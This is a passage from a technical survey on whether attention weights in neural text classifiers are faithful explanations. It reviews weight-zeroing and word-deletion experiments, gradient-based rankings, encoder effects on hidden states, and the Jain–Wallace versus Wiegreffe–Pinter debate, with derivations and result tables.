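Attention often flipped decisions faster than a random order, so the weights do contain some information about importance. In the models with an encoder, though, attention was often much slower than either the gradient or the product of gradient and attention. Serrano and Smith show the fractions in box plots without printing the averages, but they do give two counts for the comparison with gradients:

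- In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts.
- In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order was faster outnumbered those on which the attention order was faster by at least 1.6 to 1.

The remaining texts produced ties, which are likely when there are only four or five sentences to remove. In the models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

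Serrano and Smith also added up the original attention weights of the items removed before the decision flipped. For most models, this total was lower by around 0.25 or more with the gradient or product order than with the attention order. In the constructed example, it is 0.3 with the gradient order and 0.8 with the attention order. They interpret this gap as a sign that the rankings differ on heavily weighted items, not just on the many items with tiny weights. This is useful evidence because Jain and Wallace's correlations could not distinguish between these two kinds of difference.

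In an appendix, they repeat the single-removal test with the top item from each of the other rankings. The table gives the percentage of texts in which removing that one item changed the decision, again for the recurrent models.

| Model | Dataset | Top by attention | Top by gradient | Top by gradient × attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Yahoo Answers | 9.2 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Hierarchical | IMDB | 14.4 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
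| Hierarchical | Amazon | 10.3 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Hierarchical | Yelp | 10.4 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Flat | Yahoo Answers | 9.3 | 7.7 | 13.8 |
| Flat | IMDB | 14.6 | 11.0 | 18.5 |
| Flat | Amazon | 7.9 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Flat | Yelp | 8.3 | 7.8 | 11.0 |

In all 24 models, removing the item with the largest product of gradient and attention weight flipped more decisions than removing the item with the largest attention weight. Serrano and Smith write that removing the item with the largest gradient flipped fewer decisions than removing the most attended item in 14 of the 24 models, but the percentages they print show this in 10. Nine of those 10 are flat models, in which most attention weights are tiny. The item with the largest gradient may have almost no weight in these models, so removing it has little effect.

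They infer from this comparison that the gradient order's overall advantage comes from texts that need several removals. This fits the results for the flat recurrent models, where removing the item ranked first by gradient worked no better than removing the one ranked first by attention, and usually worse. But in the hierarchical recurrent models, the gradient order was already ahead at the first removal.

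### Why the product order does best

The output layer in these models is linear, which makes it possible to work out the best order of removal. Take the case of two classes, and include any constant from the output layer in each $v_i$. (This is harmless, because the weights always sum to 1.) If the original score $s$ is positive, the score after removing a set of items $R$ is

$$s_R = \frac{s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i v_i}{1 - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i}$$

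As long as some weight is left, the denominator is positive, so the decision flips exactly when $\alpha_i v_i$ summed over the removed items exceeds $s$. Removing the items with the largest $\alpha_i v_i$ first therefore flips it with the fewest removals. Apart from the constant, this is the order of gradient times attention. In the constructed example, the product order correctly begins with item 2.

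The same reasoning applies to simpler classifiers. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes Martens and Provost's method for linear models, which ranks the words in a document by each word's coefficient times its value. This yields the smallest possible explanation.

With five or ten classes, the product order is only an approximation, because the gradient reflects how an item affects the top class relative to all the others together, while a flip requires only one rival class to overtake it. Serrano and Smith treat the smallest flipping set as impractical to compute because the number of subsets grows exponentially, but with a linear output layer, one can find it without trying every subset. For each rival class, one sorts the items by how much they add to the top class's lead over that rival and counts the removals needed to erase the lead.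 The lowest count across rivals is the size of the smallest set.

The effect of removing an item depends on both $\alpha_i$ and $v_i$. The attention ranking uses only $\alpha_i$ and the gradient ranking uses essentially $v_i$, while the product ranking uses both, so it is unsurprising that the product did best. The gradient could have done worse than attention, however. Its lead means that in most of these models, ignoring what an item contributes hurts the ranking more than ignoring how much weight it has.

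Attention weights also have no sign, so an item may have a high weight because it is strong evidence against the predicted class. Removing it then makes the prediction stronger, which counts against attention in the ranking test. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that one could define importance more loosely, so that the highest weights need only mark the items with the most influence towards any class. They did not test attention by that standard because they had no clear way to compare an item's influence across several classes.

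### Was there a better single item to remove?

In the recurrent models, removing the product's top item flipped between 10.8% and 18.5% of decisions, and removing attention's top item flipped 67% to 85% as many. Since the product order is close to the best possible, most texts probably had no single item whose removal would have changed the decision, and a better ranking could have improved the figures only modestly. The single-removal results therefore look better for attention than the high share of unchanged decisions suggests.

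Trying every possible removal would show how few are needed to change a decision. *Reading Why* (Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak, 2026) reports a figure of this kind for deleting single words. Its model, a transformer designed so that parts of it could run on optical hardware or a quantum computer, decides whether one short sentence follows from another. Some single deletion changed the model's answer in 53% of the sentence pairs, and deleting the word ranked first by the paper's own importance measure changed it in 44%. The 53% is the most that any method of choosing one word could achieve, so it gives a standard for judging the 44%. The paper also reports that attention weights accounted for the model's answers less well than the importance measure did.

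### Flips that come late

In many of the models, Serrano and Smith had to remove a large share of the items before the decision changed, whichever removal order they used. They found this less surprising in the hierarchical models, which have only a few sentences to remove. In the flat recurrent models, the text usually has hundreds of words and a few of them have most of the weight, yet the decision often changed only after many words with tiny weights had also been removed. In several of the box plots, the median or even the lower quartile of the fraction removed is at or very close to 1, so in at least half of the cases plotted there, they had to remove all or nearly all of the items.

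A fraction of exactly 1 means that the decision held until Serrano and Smith replaced the last item with zeros. The new decision is the class that the model assigns without any text, so the flip doesn't show that the last word was decisive.

Serrano and Smith argue that an explanation involving hundreds of words would be too large for a person to take in, even if all of them were necessary. But when a decision flips only after many words are removed, that does not show that the model needed them all. Once the remaining attention weights are rescaled, the score is an average of the remaining items' contributions. If every item favours the predicted class, any one of them is enough to produce the decision, so it cannot flip while one item is left. Late flips are therefore expected when most of the vectors favour the same class. Serrano and Smith suspect that recurrent encoders cause this by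 spreading the evidence from a few words across many vectors, since flips came much sooner in flat models with convolutional encoders or none.

In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison between attention order and random order on another kind of recurrent network. They report that attention ranked the vectors more precisely after they changed the encoder to make those vectors less alike.

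### Deleting the words instead

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) ran a similar test in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, but deleted words from the text instead of zeroing their attention weights. They used the test to evaluate a modified attention mechanism, with ordinary attention as the baseline. The table shows the average share of the text they had to delete before the decision changed with ordinary attention. The figures are averaged over five encoders and two formulas for the attention scores.

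| Dataset | Average words | Attention order | Gradient order | Gradient × attention order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20 | 45% | 35% | 33% |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 22 | 88% | 78% | 77% |
| IMDB | 185 | 38% | 19% | 17% |
| AG News | 34 | 59% | 49% | 46% |
| Anaemia summaries | 2,180 | 28% | 13% | 10% |

The algebra for the linear output layer doesn't cover deletion, which also changes the remaining words' vectors and weights. Chrysostomou and Aletras calculated their gradients with respect to the attention weights, so the gradients might not have remained a better guide than attention when words were deleted. They did on all five datasets, and multiplying them by the attention weights improved the results slightly more.

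Deleting only the top word gave results similar to those in Serrano and Smith's appendix. With the common tanh formula for attention, deleting the word ranked highest by attention flipped the decision in 8.4% of texts, compared with 8.2% for the gradient and 11.7% for their product. Again, attention was no worse than the gradient for choosing one item but clearly worse for choosing a set.

Decisions can also flip late when words are deleted instead of weights being zeroed. In the anaemia summaries, even the product order required deleting about 220 words per text before the decision changed. For the tweets, every order required deleting more than three quarters of the words, probably because many of the decisions were that the tweet mentioned no drug reaction, and deleting words cannot easily create such a mention. Jain and Wallace's results were similar for patients without diabetes, where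 the decision did not depend on any particular word.

On some texts, however, deleting far fewer words flipped the decision. For IMDB reviews and a recurrent encoder with tanh attention, Chrysostomou and Aletras also ranked the words by integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The decision flipped after they deleted 7% of the text in this order, compared with 18% when they ranked the words by leave-one-out importance, the effect of deleting each word alone. Leave-one-out importance measures the effect of a single deletion exactly, but it isn't necessarily the best guide to which words to delete together.

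Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested scaled dot-product attention, a formula used in transformers that Serrano and Smith had acknowledged leaving untested. Attention did worse with this formula than with tanh attention. On average, changing the decision required removing 60% of the text in attention order, compared with 41% in product order. With tanh attention, the figures were 44% and 32%.

Both sets of experiments use classification tasks, where the model's decision is fairly hard to change. In translation or language modelling, the model chooses among thousands of words, and removing almost any item might change its first choice. Serrano and Smith therefore think that decision flips would be too coarse a measure for such tasks, and that researchers would first have to decide how large a change in the output is meaningful.

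## Why can removing a highly attended token change so little?

When Serrano and Smith removed the item with the highest attention weight, the classifier usually kept its decision. The effect of removing an item depends on both its weight, which a heatmap shows, and how much its vector differs from the rest, which a heatmap doesn't show. Removing an item that made up most of the weighted sum can therefore change little if its vector is similar to the others.

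### What zeroing does to the weighted sum

Let $h = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$ be the weighted sum. Zeroing the weight of item $i$ takes $\alpha_i h_i$ out of it, and rescaling divides what is left by $1-\alpha_i$:

$$h' = \frac{h - \alpha_i h_i}{1 - \alpha_i}$$

Subtracting the original sum gives the change:

$$h' - h = \frac{h - \alpha_i h_i - (1-\alpha_i)h}{1-\alpha_i} = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(h - h_i)$$

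The fraction depends only on the weight, and equals 4 when the weight is 0.8. The bracket is the difference between the average vector and the removed one. If $h_i$ equals the average, removing it changes nothing, even if its weight is 0.8.

With a linear output layer, the score changes in the same way:

$$s' - s = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(s - v_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is item $i$'s contribution, which is the score the model would give if all the attention weight were on that item. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, call this the token's polarity score and write the score of a whole text as the attention-weighted average of its tokens' polarity scores.

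The table applies the formula to the constructed four-item example, where $s = 0.35$ and a positive score means a positive prediction.

| Item removed | $\alpha_i$ | $\alpha_i/(1-\alpha_i)$ | $v_i$ | $s - v_i$ | Change in score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 2 | −1.65 | −0.71 | −0.36 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | −1 | 1.35 | +0.24 | 0.59 |
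| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −4 | 4.35 | +0.23 | 0.58 |

The new scores match those from removing the items directly. Item 1 has by far the largest weight, but removing it changes the score least because its contribution of 0.2 is close to the average of 0.35. Item 1 favours the positive class, but less than the other items do on average, so removing it raises the score.

A weight close to 1 makes the fraction very large, but it also pulls the average towards $h_i$, which shrinks the bracket. If $h'$ is the new average, taken over the remaining vectors, the change is $\alpha_i(h' - h_i)$, which is never larger than the gap between $h'$ and $h_i$.

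Similar reasoning covers permuted and adversarial weights. If new weights $\alpha'$ replace the old ones,

$$|s' - s| \le \mathrm{TVD}(\alpha, \alpha')\,(\max_j v_j - \min_j v_j)$$

Suppose every token in a text has a $v_j$ between 1.9 and 2.1. The probability of the positive class then stays between 0.87 and 0.89 whatever the attention weights are, so a search for a very different heatmap with the same output is bound to succeed.

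The difference between a token's score and the text's score also affects how the attention layer is trained. In Sun and Lu's derivation, this difference multiplies each token's term in the gradient, so a token whose score equals the text's score contributes nothing. When all the vectors in a text give nearly the same score, training does little to favor one set of weights over another. This may be one way a comma ends up with a large weight.

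### Misranked vectors and vectors that don't stand for words

A heatmap can mislead in two separate ways. First, the weights can misrank the vectors, as in the constructed example, which involves no encoder.

The other possible explanation is that the weights rank the vectors correctly, but each vector no longer represents a single word. Suppose a recurrent encoder carries most of the information about "waste" into the vector for the full stop after it, and most of the attention weight is on that vector. Setting that weight to zero flips the decision, so the weight is on the right vector, but the heatmap highlights the full stop instead of "waste".

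Zeroing attention weights can detect only whether they misrank the importance of the encoder's vectors. Testing whether each vector represents the word at its position requires other evidence, such as a comparison of models whose encoders mix in different amounts of context.

### How far the encoder spreads a word's signal

Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders spread a word's signal over many vectors. This had a precedent in machine translation, where recurrent encoders can shift a word's information to a neighbouring position, so that the attention weights align words one place off.

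In the flat models, flipping a decision required removing the most words with a recurrent encoder, far fewer with a convolutional one, and the fewest with no encoder. In the Amazon model without an encoder, at most 12.4% of reviews required removing more than half of the words, whichever of the four removal orders Serrano and Smith used. The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was much smaller in the hierarchical models, which attend to sentences. They think this is because a document has few sentences, so a convolutional window of two sentences on either side already covers much of it.

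The models without an encoder were also the ones where attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the high correlations Jain and Wallace found with their averaging encoder.

Early flips alone are not evidence for attention, however, because random removal also mostly flipped decisions sooner in the models without an encoder. Serrano and Smith interpret this as a sign that these models' decisions are more brittle. The models were also less accurate than the flat recurrent models, by 3.2 percentage points on Yahoo Answers, 3.7 on IMDB, 6.4 on Amazon and 4.1 on Yelp.

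The single-removal results in Serrano and Smith's appendix help separate the two failures. The table gives the percentage of texts in which removing one word changed a flat model's decision. The removed word is either the one with the highest attention weight or the one with the highest product of gradient and attention. The second is close to the best single choice.

| Dataset | Recurrent, attention | Recurrent, product | Convolutional, attention | Convolutional, product | No encoder, attention | No encoder, product |
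|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.3 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 6.5 | 21.2 |
| IMDB | 14.6 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 27.2 | 27.9 | 36.8 |
| Amazon | 7.9 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 35.4 | 27.3 | 39.7 |
| Yelp | 8.3 | 11.0 | 12.9 | 21.7 | 15.5 | 28.6 |

The figures for the product are about 1.5 to 3.5 times as high without an encoder as with a recurrent encoder. Without an encoder, the decision therefore depends on a single item in many more texts, as one would expect if recurrent encoders spread the signal.

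Attention weights were no better at identifying that item in the models without an encoder. In the recurrent models, removing the item with the highest attention weight flipped 67% to 79% as many decisions as removing the item ranked first by the product. In the models without an encoder, it flipped 31% to 76% as many. On Yahoo Answers, as the encoder's reach shrank, removing the word with the highest attention weight flipped fewer decisions, while removing the word ranked first by the product flipped more. Recurrent encoders therefore cannot be the only cause of the misranking.

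In the models without an encoder, removing the word ranked highest by gradient flipped even fewer decisions, between 4.8% and 19.9% of them. So in these models, ranking by attention can give a better word to remove than ranking by gradient, but still one well short of the best choice.

Sun and Lu's analysis suggests why attention does comparatively well there. They study a model without an encoder and assume for simplicity that each word is typical of positive texts, typical of negative texts or neutral. With a suitable scaling factor in the attention formula, training tends to raise the attention scores of words typical of either class and leave those of neutral words roughly unchanged. Words with a strong polarity therefore tend to get large weights. But a word that counts against the predicted class can also get a large weight. This would explain why the product, which accounts for direction,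 still does better. If the scaling factor is too large, positive and negative words tend to get attention scores of opposite signs, and the heatmap then mainly highlights the words of one class.

*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) studies a similar one-layer model. The paper measures a word's relevance by how often it appears in texts of one class compared with the other. Attention can be judged against this measure when a word has the same vector in every text, but a recurrent encoder gives the word a different vector in each context.

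### What a single hidden state predicts

The encoder comparison shows the spreading only indirectly, because the models differ in accuracy and brittleness as well as in context. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) examined the hidden states of a recurrent classifier directly by passing each one through the output layer on its own. This gives the prediction the model would make if all the attention were on that position. These predictions are the $v_i$ from the derivation, converted to probabilities.

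In one plotted sentence from a film review, most positions, taken alone, gave nearly the same probability as the full model, although many of the words were neutral. Across correctly classified texts, the average probability from a single position was 0.71 on SST and 0.89 on the business and world news articles, where 0.5 would be neutral. Not every word in a news article is evidence for its topic, so the encoder must have copied much of that evidence between positions.

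Tutek and Šnajder then retrained the classifier with a penalty on the distance between each hidden state and the embedding of its own word. They call this tying. The table compares the classifier with and without tying, using the common tanh formula for attention. F1 measures classification performance by combining precision and recall, and is given as a percentage.

| Dataset | Single-position probability, ordinary | Single-position probability, tied | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | F1 lost by permuting weights, ordinary | F1 lost by permuting weights, tied |
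|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.71 | 0.59 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 0.89 | 0.62 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.81 | 0.58 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 0.63 | 0.53 | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 |
| Anaemia summaries | 0.57 | 0.53 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Tying brought the average position closer to neutral and lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points. Permuting the weights then did more damage. Tutek and Šnajder also estimated how much information a hidden state retains about the word at its position. Tying raised this estimate from 2.5 to 5.2 for the most frequent words in IMDB. Permuting or zeroing the weights can't provide this kind of evidence about how well vectors match words.

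Appending each word's embedding to its hidden state had much less effect. On SST, permuting the weights then lowered performance by 4.7 points, slightly less than in the ordinary model. The output layer can still use the part of the vector that contains the context, so adding the word's embedding doesn't ensure that the prediction depends on it.

They also stacked more recurrent layers, which let the encoder mix words together more. On IMDB, the loss from permuting the attention weights fell from 13.4 points with one layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, while F1 hardly changed. The same pattern appeared on the other three datasets, though they describe these experiments as preliminary.

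A larger loss after permutation shows that the weights matter more to the output, but they may still rank the vectors incorrectly. In the constructed example, the contributions range from −4 to 2, so permuting the weights could change the score a great deal even though the largest weight is on the wrong item.

### Evidence that appears more than once

Sometimes the text is repetitive. Serrano and Smith give the example of a question about sport in which several sentences would each be enough to classify it by topic.

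Suppose a question has three sentences about sport, each with a contribution of 2, and two neutral sentences with contributions of 0. The sport sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the neutral ones have weights of 0.1 each. The score for "sport" is 1.6, and 1.0 of that comes from the first sentence. Removing that sentence lowers the score only to $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$, because the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Removing the second as well lowers it to about 0.67, and it reaches zero only when all three are removed.

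The sentence with the largest weight supplied the largest part of the score, and every sentence about sport has a weight at least as high as those of the neutral sentences, so the small effect of the first removal is not evidence against attention here. Removing a sentence tests whether it was necessary given the rest of the text, and a sentence can contribute most of the score without being necessary.

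Mohankumar and colleagues observed the opposite in question answering. The answer is usually a word or phrase in the passage, and the attention weights of an ordinary LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, tend to fall on it. The model can't give the answer once its vectors are removed, so the decision flips after few removals. In paraphrase detection, the decision took more removals to flip, which they attribute to the need to read the whole sentence.

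Zeroing cannot distinguish repetition in the text from repetition that the encoder created, because both leave other vectors that support the same class. Deleting the words and running the encoder again can help tell them apart. If only one sentence mentions sport, deleting it also removes its influence on every other vector, but if three sentences do, deleting one leaves the evidence in the other two. However, the remaining text may be unlike anything in the training data, which can also change the output.

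### Hidden states that point the same way

Mohankumar and colleagues measured directly how similar the hidden states within a text are. They average the cosine of the angle between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states, a measure called conicity:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(h_i, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j$$

Conicity is the average cosine similarity between each of a model's hidden vectors and their mean, so it is 1 when all the vectors point in the same direction. For ordinary LSTMs it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. Weighted averages of vectors in a narrow cone stay in that cone, so Mohankumar and colleagues argue that quite different attention weights can produce similar sums and outputs.

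They then made the hidden states less alike in two ways. The diversity LSTM is an ordinary LSTM trained with an added penalty proportional to conicity. The orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with conicity in brackets, for selected datasets. The last column is for a network that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

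| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 (0.68) | 80.0 (0.20) | 80.1 (0.28) | 80.1 |
| IMDB | 89.5 (0.69) | 88.5 (0.08) | 88.7 (0.18) | 88.3 |
| Amazon | 93.7 (0.50) | 92.9 (0.05) | 93.0 (0.16) | 87.9 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 (0.61) | 92.0 (0.08) | 87.1 (0.12) | 85.4 |
| SNLI | 78.2 (0.56) | 77.0 (0.12) | 76.5 (0.27) | 75.4 |
| bAbI, two supporting sentences | 40.1 (0.48) | 40.2 (0.05) | 56.1 (0.21) | 33.2 |
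| CNN | 63.1 (0.45) | 58.2 (0.06) | 54.3 (0.07) | 37.4 |

The diversity LSTM usually lost little accuracy. Its largest loss was 4.9 points, on CNN, where the orthogonal LSTM lost 8.8. On SST, neither version did better than the network without context, so an explainable classifier for those sentences did not need the recurrent encoder. On Amazon and in question answering, the new LSTMs still clearly outperformed that network.

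Mohankumar and colleagues repeated both earlier tests on the new models. With ordinary LSTMs, they found, like Serrano and Smith, that on several datasets they had to remove a large fraction of the hidden states before the decision flipped. With the diversity and orthogonal LSTMs, removing hidden states in order of attention flipped the decision much sooner. Permuting the attention weights also changed these models' output substantially, while on several datasets it had barely affected the ordinary LSTM. They present these results as plots, without printed averages.

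The derivation predicts these results, since making the vectors less alike tends to increase $h - h_i$. The results are weaker evidence that attention now ranks the vectors well, because Mohankumar and colleagues compared attention order only with random order, not with the gradient or product orders that had outperformed it in Serrano and Smith's experiments.

They did compare attention weights with gradients, using Pearson correlation, which is less affected than Kendall's tau by the many unimportant words. The average correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon and from 0.71 to 0.83 on SST, though it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. As with the averaging encoder, the correlation should rise somewhat if each vector now depends more on its own word, even if the weights are no better chosen.

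Conicity is also an imperfect measure of whether attention matters. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are almost parallel, but an output layer that uses only the second coordinate would assign them to opposite classes. The importance of attention depends on how much the vectors differ in the directions that affect the output, which Tutek and Šnajder's single-position predictions measure more directly.

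Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may summarise the whole context instead of representing their own words, and the attention on punctuation is some evidence for this. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention. In the diversity LSTM, its share of attention fell to 3.1%. On Amazon, it fell from 34.0% to 13.8%, still above punctuation's 10.5% share of the tokens.

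A closer check on words measured the total attention on a short set of words, selected by a separate model trained to keep enough words for the classifier to still make its prediction. On SST the total rose from 0.35 with the ordinary LSTM to 0.62 with the diversity LSTM, although the selected set was shorter. On Amazon it rose only from 0.35 to 0.40 while the selected share of the text grew from 16% to 24%, so the attention per selected word fell.

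## Do these experiments show that attention is not explanation?

Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention modules "do not provide meaningful explanations". Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) dispute this in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Their paper grew out of a blog post. Jain replied with a post of his own, he and Wallace then revised their preprint, and the paper addresses that revised version.

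Wiegreffe and Pinter object to the experiments with shuffled and adversarial weights. They accept the finding that attention correlates poorly with gradients and leave-one-out importance, and call those experiments convincing. Neely and colleagues later rejected this part.

### Two objections to changing the weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter first object that attention weights are computed by a layer of the model, whose parameters were trained together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace bypassed this layer and supplied their own weights separately for each text. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, this removes the reason for looking at the weights, which is that the model learned to attend to those tokens. A convincing alternative would be a trained model that produces different weights across the whole dataset.

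The per-text search has a lot of freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and since the attention weights sum to 1, 178 of them can be chosen freely. In a two-class model with a linear output layer, keeping the prediction constant adds only one equation, $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i = s$, which leaves a 177-dimensional space of other heatmaps for a single review. A trained attention layer has less freedom because it has to produce the weights for all 25,000 training reviews from the same few parameters.

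The other objection is that finding a second explanation does not refute the first. Several sets of attention weights may lead to the same prediction, but the trained model still uses one particular set. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention provides an explanation, which need not be the only one.

How much this supports attention as an explanation depends on what an explanation has to do. If it only has to be plausible, a second plausible explanation doesn't count against the first, and testing plausibility would require asking people about both, which Jain and Wallace did not do. But Jain and Wallace were asking about faithfulness, and Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that requiring a unique explanation makes sense in that case. They write that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, attention does not reveal how the model got from the input to the output.

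Jain and Wiegreffe later gave a joint talk that summarises Jain's blog reply, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). Jain agreed that experiments should vary the attention layer, not the heatmap, but asked why researchers then display heatmaps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention identifies the one the model used. He acknowledged that he and Wallace had taken faithfulness for granted without saying so clearly enough.

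Jain's question about heatmaps is a good one, because a heatmap of one review is meant to explain one prediction. That explanation is doubtful if the output layer would have given the same answer with the weight on other words, even if the attention layer was unlikely to put it there.

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is not Explanation*, go further than either side and claim that attention layers cannot provide causal explanations. According to Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, the argument is that a causal explanation requires intervening on attention while everything else stays the same, which a neural network does not allow. If that is right, it rules out both the tests and the claim that a word's high weight caused the prediction. But the argument seems too strong for these classifiers, because an experimenter can change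 the weights while holding the text, the encoder's vectors and the learned parameters constant. It is still unclear how much the result reveals about the model's normal operation.

### Do the objections apply to attention zeroing?

Wiegreffe and Pinter raise both objections against Jain and Wallace. Extending them to Serrano and Smith's removal of attention weights is an inference, and the two objections do not apply equally well there.

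The objection that a trained layer computes the weights does apply. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so zeroing overrides the attention layer and gives the output layer a sum that the model would not have computed for that text. But the override is milder than a shuffle. After item $i$ is gone and the other weights have grown to fill the gap, the weight of item $t$ is

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_i} = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(s_k)}$$

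Setting the attention weight on $h_i$ to zero and renormalizing the other weights gives exactly what the attention layer would compute if the encoder passed it every vector except $h_i$. Each remaining vector keeps the score that the trained layer gave it, whereas shuffling separates vectors from their scores. The test is still artificial because the remaining vectors contain traces of the removed word.

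Deleting tokens avoids the objection to overriding attention weights, because the whole model runs again and recomputes them. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that ranking tokens by gradient worked better than ranking them by attention under deletion too, so the advantage of gradients doesn't depend on overriding the attention layer.

The zeroing results weigh against attention even if two explanations of a prediction can coexist. Jain and Wallace drew their conclusion from a second heatmap that left the prediction unchanged. Serrano and Smith instead removed items in different orders and counted how many removals each order needed to change the decision. That count does not depend on how many explanations the prediction has. When the gradient order flips a decision after fewer removals than the attention order, attention has ranked some less influential items too high.

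### Does the classifier need its attention weights?

In their own tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether learning the attention weights improves classification. They retrained the recurrent classifiers with every weight set to $1/T$, so that the model averages the encoder's vectors. The table compares F1 with learned and uniform weights.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Difference |
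|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter drop the two news datasets from their later tests because, they write, "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They keep SST as a borderline case. One of the dropped datasets, 20 Newsgroups, produced some of Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations.

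However, retraining lets the encoder adapt to uniform weights, so the test shows whether some classifier could work without learned attention weights, not whether the original classifier depended on them. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested both, by using uniform weights throughout training and testing and by swapping them into an already trained model at test time. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, except for Multi30k, a translation dataset, where it gives the change in BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

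| Dataset | Input | Score with learned weights | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Permuted in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | One text | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| IMDB | One text | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp | One text | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | Two texts | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN | Two texts | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
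| Multi30k | Translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

On IMDB, a model trained without learned attention lost less than one point, but a model trained with it lost 6.3 points when its attention weights were made uniform. So the original classifier relied on its weights, even though the task didn't require them. On AG News, the classifier hardly relied on them, which supports the decision to leave that dataset out.

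Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention weights explain predictions in tasks with two texts and in translation, but not in classifying a single text. With only one text, each token's score depends on that token's own vector, so they argue that the layer acts as a gate, a component that scales each vector up or down. They infer that its weights do not reflect the reasons for the prediction. That inference is weak, because a gate can still determine which vectors the output depends on by blocking some and letting others through.

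With uniform weights, accuracy on SNLI falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three equally common classes. In the model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, only the first sentence's vectors enter the weighted sum, and the second sentence affects the output solely through the attention weights. Uniform weights therefore leave the classifier with no information about the second sentence. Such a model needs attention, but the loss of accuracy doesn't show that the words with the highest weights were the ones that mattered.

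Their repetition of Serrano and Smith's single-removal test is more relevant. In tasks with two input texts and in translation, removing the item with the highest attention weight changed the output substantially more than removing a random item, while in tasks with a single text the difference was small. They did not try removing the item with the largest gradient, which could have changed the output even more. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Ding and colleagues in which gradient-based methods matched source words to their translations better than attention did, so attention may not be the best guide even in translation, the task it was invented for.

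Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to a prediction. The test used 200 examples per task, half of them with permuted weights. On IMDB, in 74.5% of the examples with permuted weights, the prediction was correct but the annotators found the highlighted words irrelevant. On bAbI, a set of short artificial stories, the figure was 14.5%. Vashishth and colleagues take this difference as evidence that attention reflects the model's reasoning on bAbI.

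The annotators' judgements are evidence only of plausibility. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. The accuracy in the same experiment is more useful and needs no annotators. Permuting the weights lowered it from 98% to 24% on bAbI but only from 91% to 84% on IMDB.

### How different can a trained model's heatmaps be?

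Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can produce different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models per dataset with different random seeds to see how much variation is normal. On SST, the weights varied surprisingly little between models. For patients without diabetes, they varied a great deal with the seed alone, so Jain and Wallace's search finding very different weights for the same patients is less impressive.

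This comparison can also be evidence against attention as an explanation, because if retraining changes the heatmap but not the predictions, a reader has less reason to trust any single heatmap. In their 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe list high variation between seeds as a possible reason not to treat attention as faithful.

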